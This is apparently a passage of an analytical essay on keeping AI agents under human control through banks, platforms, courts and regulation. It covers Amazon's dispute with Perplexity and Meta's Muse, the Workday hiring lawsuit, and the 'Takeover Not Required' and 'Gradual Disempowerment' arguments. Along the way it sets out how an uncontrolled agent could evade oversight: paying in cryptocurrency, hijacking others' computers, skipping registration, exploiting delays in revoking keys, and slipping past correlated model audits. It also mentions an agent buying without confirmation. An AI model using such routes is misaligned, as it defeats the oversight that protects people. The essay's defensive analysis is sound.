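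The obvious way for an AI agent to avoid these controls is to use cryptocurrency, which it could hold under a pseudonym without a bank. Denton replies that most hiring and buying still involves the regulated financial system, so the agent would usually have to exchange its cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and authorities can watch the exchanges. He also expects even decentralised networks to concentrate around a few exchanges and issuers over time, though he accepts that some may stay hard to control.

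Denton's proposal works against an agent that has to pay an electrician. It works less well against one that earns cryptocurrency online and buys computing power from a seller who accepts it, since that agent never needs an exchange. An agent that broke into other people's computers wouldn't have to pay for them. Still, large projects need many suppliers, and few would agree to work only for cryptocurrency. The proposal would probably limit how much an uncontrolled agent could build, even if it couldn't stop every agent.

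### Noticing in time and choosing to act

Denton shows that financial institutions could cut an agent off. This works only if the people in charge notice the problem in time and choose to act. Neither happened for years at TD Bank, which left most of its transactions unmonitored and did little about its tellers' suspicions.

Agents may be harder to notice than a man with bags of cash. Denton mentions a Washington Post journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs, including a tip and a priority fee, without asking him to confirm. The purchase would look like an ordinary grocery order to a card network. Registration would help separate agents from people, but an agent that uses its owner's password can easily go unregistered, and the agents that most need watching would have the strongest reason to avoid registration.

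Cutting off an agent's access can also take longer than it appears. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* reports that an agent's digital key may stay valid for hours after someone revokes the permission behind it. An agent able to send $100 every second could send $1.44 million in four hours. A cap of $10,000 a day would hold the loss to that amount each day, however slowly the bank reacted, so the caps in Denton's list may protect people better than the switch does.

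Someone then has to want to act, but a bank that closes a profitable account loses the income and, if it was wrong, angers the customer. Denton's idea to give the power to a public authority partly solves this, because a regulator doesn't earn fees from the account. However, the regulator would probably learn about the danger from the bank.

### Amazon's attempt to keep shopping agents out

Withdrawing access can be difficult even when a gatekeeper notices an agent and badly wants it gone. In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that users can ask to find and buy things on Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it wouldn't allow the company's AI products in its store, and it repeated this afterward.

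The dispute centred on the user-agent string, a short label that a browser can send to a website. Perplexity chose not to use a label that would show when a user had activated the Assistant. With that label, Amazon could have blocked it. Smith (2026) notes in the appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, that Amazon did identify and block the Assistant at first. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly altered the label.

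Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian laws against computer hacking. On 9 March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its AI agent off Amazon's site while the case continued. *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jones Day, says no court had previously applied this legal framework to AI agents. The appeals court suspended the order and then overturned it on 4 August.

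The court's decision depended on who was gaining access to Amazon's computers. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions but never contact Amazon's directly. The hacking law applies to a person who gains access without authorisation. The judges regarded the Assistant as a tool, so they concluded that the user was gaining access. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary shoppers into criminals. They limited the ruling to these facts and left open whether a company that exercised more control over its agent might count as gaining access itself.

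The judges wrote in a footnote to the ruling that Amazon could still regulate agents' access through the terms its customers agree to. In September the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 20 September Amazon began to block Muse, an AI assistant that Meta had launched that month, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Users saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent broke Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself, but evidently found a way to recognise it. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. In the latest ruling, issued by 1 December 2026, a judge cut parts of that complaint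 but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has made a final decision.

The Muse episode is good evidence that a gatekeeper can quickly shut out an agent built by one of the world's largest technology companies. Amazon didn't wait for a court ruling or for the agent to do something terrible. But Amazon also had strong reasons to act, because its website is the main rival to AI shopping agents and is full of advertising, and it has launched agents too. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity said that agents "don't have eyeballs" to see the advertisements. Amazon cites security and the quality of customers' shopping, and both sides may be partly right. The case doesn't show whether Amazon would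 work as hard to exclude an agent that bought more than people do.

### Making someone answer for the screening

Courts can also hear claims against the company that supplies the screening software. Derek Mobley, the applicant who received a rejection at 1:50 in the morning, sued Workday in 2023, and the case has become a test of how far a vendor is responsible for decisions made with its tools. He and the other applicants say the software disadvantages people because of race, sex, age or disability. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* reports that Judge Rita Lin has dismissed their claims of intentional discrimination but kept their claims of disparate impact, meaning that the tools put certain groups at a disadvantage whether or not anyone intended it.

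Job applicants are suing Workday over its AI hiring tools. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes a court filing in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The disputed features compare a résumé with a job advertisement, measure how well an application fits a vacancy, and find past applicants who might suit a new one. Workday says two companies built them and each customer decides whether to switch them on. The applicants argue that the tools use the same screening logic for every customer, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris.

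Much depends on whether the applicants can sue together. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let people join a group claim about age, and more than 15,000 did. In September 2026 the applicants asked her to approve much larger groups for the other claims. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age-claim group too. A hearing is due in March 2027, according to Boursorama's French-language news report *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. Lin has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

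If the applicants win, one judgment could change hiring at hundreds of employers, because they all bought from the same vendor. No recruiter reviewing one application at a time has that much influence. Using the same vendor spreads its mistakes across employers, but it also lets a court correct them in one place.

But the case will be about four years old by the time of the hearing, and employers have been able to use the tools throughout. The case also concerns only refusals, so vendors that respond only to lawsuits like it may make their software refuse fewer people. Pressure to refuse bad applicants has to come from elsewhere, such as penalties like TD Bank's.

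### The two trading firms

Even a gatekeeper that wants to keep control may find it expensive. *Takeover Not Required* argues that AI systems won't need to seize important parts of the economy because people will gladly hand them over. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of AI far more capable than humans, published the essay, but its author wrote it in their own name.

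The essay describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally powerful AI systems that recommend trades. One has a team examine every recommendation before acting on it. The team asks the AI to explain itself, and if the explanation isn't clear, the team studies the code and runs simulations. The other firm does whatever its AI recommends. Once such systems reliably trade better than people, the unquestioning firm earns far more, because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. The author expects the same in other industries, until cautious organisations lose out to reckless ones.

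This is a convincing argument against asking a person to approve every decision, but it doesn't cover a firm that sets limits without reviewing individual trades. Such a firm could order its software to stop whenever it loses $1 million in a day. The rule wouldn't slow trading until losses reached that point, and the person who writes it wouldn't need to understand the trades. The example is therefore weaker evidence against the claim that permission has moved into standing rules than against the hope that it stays with reviewers.

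Regulation can also remove the reckless firm's advantage by binding both firms. Every bank in the EU will have to include meaningful human intervention when it accepts customers, so none can lawfully save money by skipping it. A bank outside the EU could still move faster, and the banks inside may lobby for a weaker rule. But laws against money laundering have imposed costly checks on competing banks for decades, and the banks have stayed in business.

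Liability addresses the same problem by changing which firm makes more money. Suppose every trade earns $1,000 and there are 250 trading days in a year. The careful firm earns $5 million from 20 reviewed trades a day, while the reckless firm earns $250 million from 1,000 unreviewed trades a day. Suppose also that unreviewed trading leads to one $300 million mistake a year that the careful firm's team would have caught. If the reckless firm pays for the whole mistake, it loses $50 million over the year, but if its clients and other investors bear $280 million of the cost, it still makes $230 million.

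Liability encourages caution by making the firm pay that $280 million. It stops working when the damage exceeds the firm's assets, because a bankrupt company can't pay the rest. The disasters that worry MIRI would cause far more damage than that, so liability is better suited to the ordinary failures of AI systems than to a takeover.

### The growing cost of withdrawal

The essay's other argument is that people become too dependent on AI systems to switch them off. Its example is a hospital that saves 100 lives a week without AI and 200 with it. Removing the AI would return the hospital to a survival rate that everyone recently accepted, but people would now see it as killing 100 patients a week. Each better system would increase the loss from going back.

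The essay calls the idea that we can just shut AI down "a fabricated option", and supports this with the US response to Thomas Edison's death in 1931. The government briefly considered cutting electricity across the country for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, so President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead. The essay admits that a tribute is a weak reason for a blackout, but argues that in a real emergency people would first have to agree that the danger existed, and experts would probably disagree about it.

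People have withdrawn access from AI systems without a large shutdown or the need to persuade a whole country. Amazon blocked Muse, and LinkedIn banned the agents that ran the start-up HurumoAI. These decisions were easy because the agents were new and few people relied on them, so they offer little guidance about an agent that keeps a hospital running. They do suggest that it is best to withdraw access early, while doing so is still easy.

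Gatekeepers can also come to depend on their own screening systems. Suppose the bank with 50,000 applicants a year once had 20 reviewers and now keeps three for difficult cases. At 36 minutes per file, three people can read about 7,500 files a year. If the bank found a serious fault in its software and switched it off, 85 percent of applicants would have to wait. The manager has the authority to switch it off, but she might leave it running while the vendor tries to fix it.

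### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a deeper reason to doubt that people will keep these powers. It argues that economies and states have served people reasonably well partly because they have needed them as workers, customers and taxpayers. This need gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it, in addition to the influence they exercise deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy.

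If AI systems do the work, companies lose one of their main reasons to treat people well. People who no longer earn wages also have less to spend, so they have less influence as customers. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. All of this can happen without an AI system seeking power or breaking a rule.

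The argument applies directly to gatekeepers such as Amazon, which can shut out agents and stay in business because it has plenty of human customers who shop for themselves. If agents placed 80 percent of its orders, blocking them would mean giving up most of its sales. Amazon would have the same legal right to refuse them, perhaps under the same terms of service, but using that right could ruin the company.

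The best reply is that a government can require a bank to keep people in charge even if the bank would profit more without them, and can enforce the rule against every competitor. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this reply. They expect companies that gain from replacing people to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which would weaken such laws.

That is a forecast, and today's economy still looks very different from the one they describe. By their own figures, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP and workers' pay about 60 percent, so voters and workers still have a great deal of influence over the rules. Their argument gives people a reason to write strict rules for automated gates soon, because such rules may be harder to pass when institutions depend less on the people asking for them.

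### When AI drafts the rules and audits the decisions

So far, people have written the rules and done the audits, but institutions have the same reasons to automate this work as they had to automate approvals. Vaibhav Antil, who runs the privacy software company Privado, told ITPro that because agents act around the clock at machine speed, companies will have to govern them at the same speed. Companies like his stand to profit if he is right, but an employee can't check thousands of actions a minute.

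An AI system that drafts rules doesn't necessarily take control away from people. Suppose the bank's AI proposes raising the risk limit from 30 to 35. The manager can spend a week on the proposal, ask who would be approved under the new limit, and reject it. If she receives ten proposals a year, she is probably a better check on the software than a reviewer who reads hundreds of files. But if the AI adjusts the limit every hour and sends her a weekly summary, she has the same problem as the reviewer, with too much to read and only the software's account to rely on.

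People can also lose control of a rule without noticing that it has changed. ITPro reports that Google disabled a feature that businesses had used to keep data about their visitors from reaching its advertising network. Right after that, the share of American websites that ignored visitors' requests to opt out rose from 81 to 87 percent. The timing doesn't prove that Google's change caused the whole increase. But many businesses had relied on a setting that another company could remove, and a bank that rents its screening system is in a similar position.

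Automated audits have a different weakness, which is that language models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the screening software has wrongly accepted 100 companies. An auditing model that detects 70 percent of such mistakes will find about 70 of them if its own errors are independent of the software's. If it makes the same mistake as the software on 60 of the companies and detects 70 percent of the other 40, it will find only about 28. The bank's managers would then receive a report showing far fewer errors than the software had made.

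The records may not help the auditor much either. According to ITPro, most systems can show who had permission to ask an agent to act, but not why the agent did what it did once it had access. An auditor of the air-quality company would find the owner's genuine passport and her valid instruction to the AI system, and might see no reason to look further.

The bank could check both models by having people read some complete files without an AI summary. It could also test the models with invented applications, including one from a company that an AI system runs alone. If the screener accepted that company and the auditing model didn't flag it, the manager would learn about the gap from a test rather than from a real customer.
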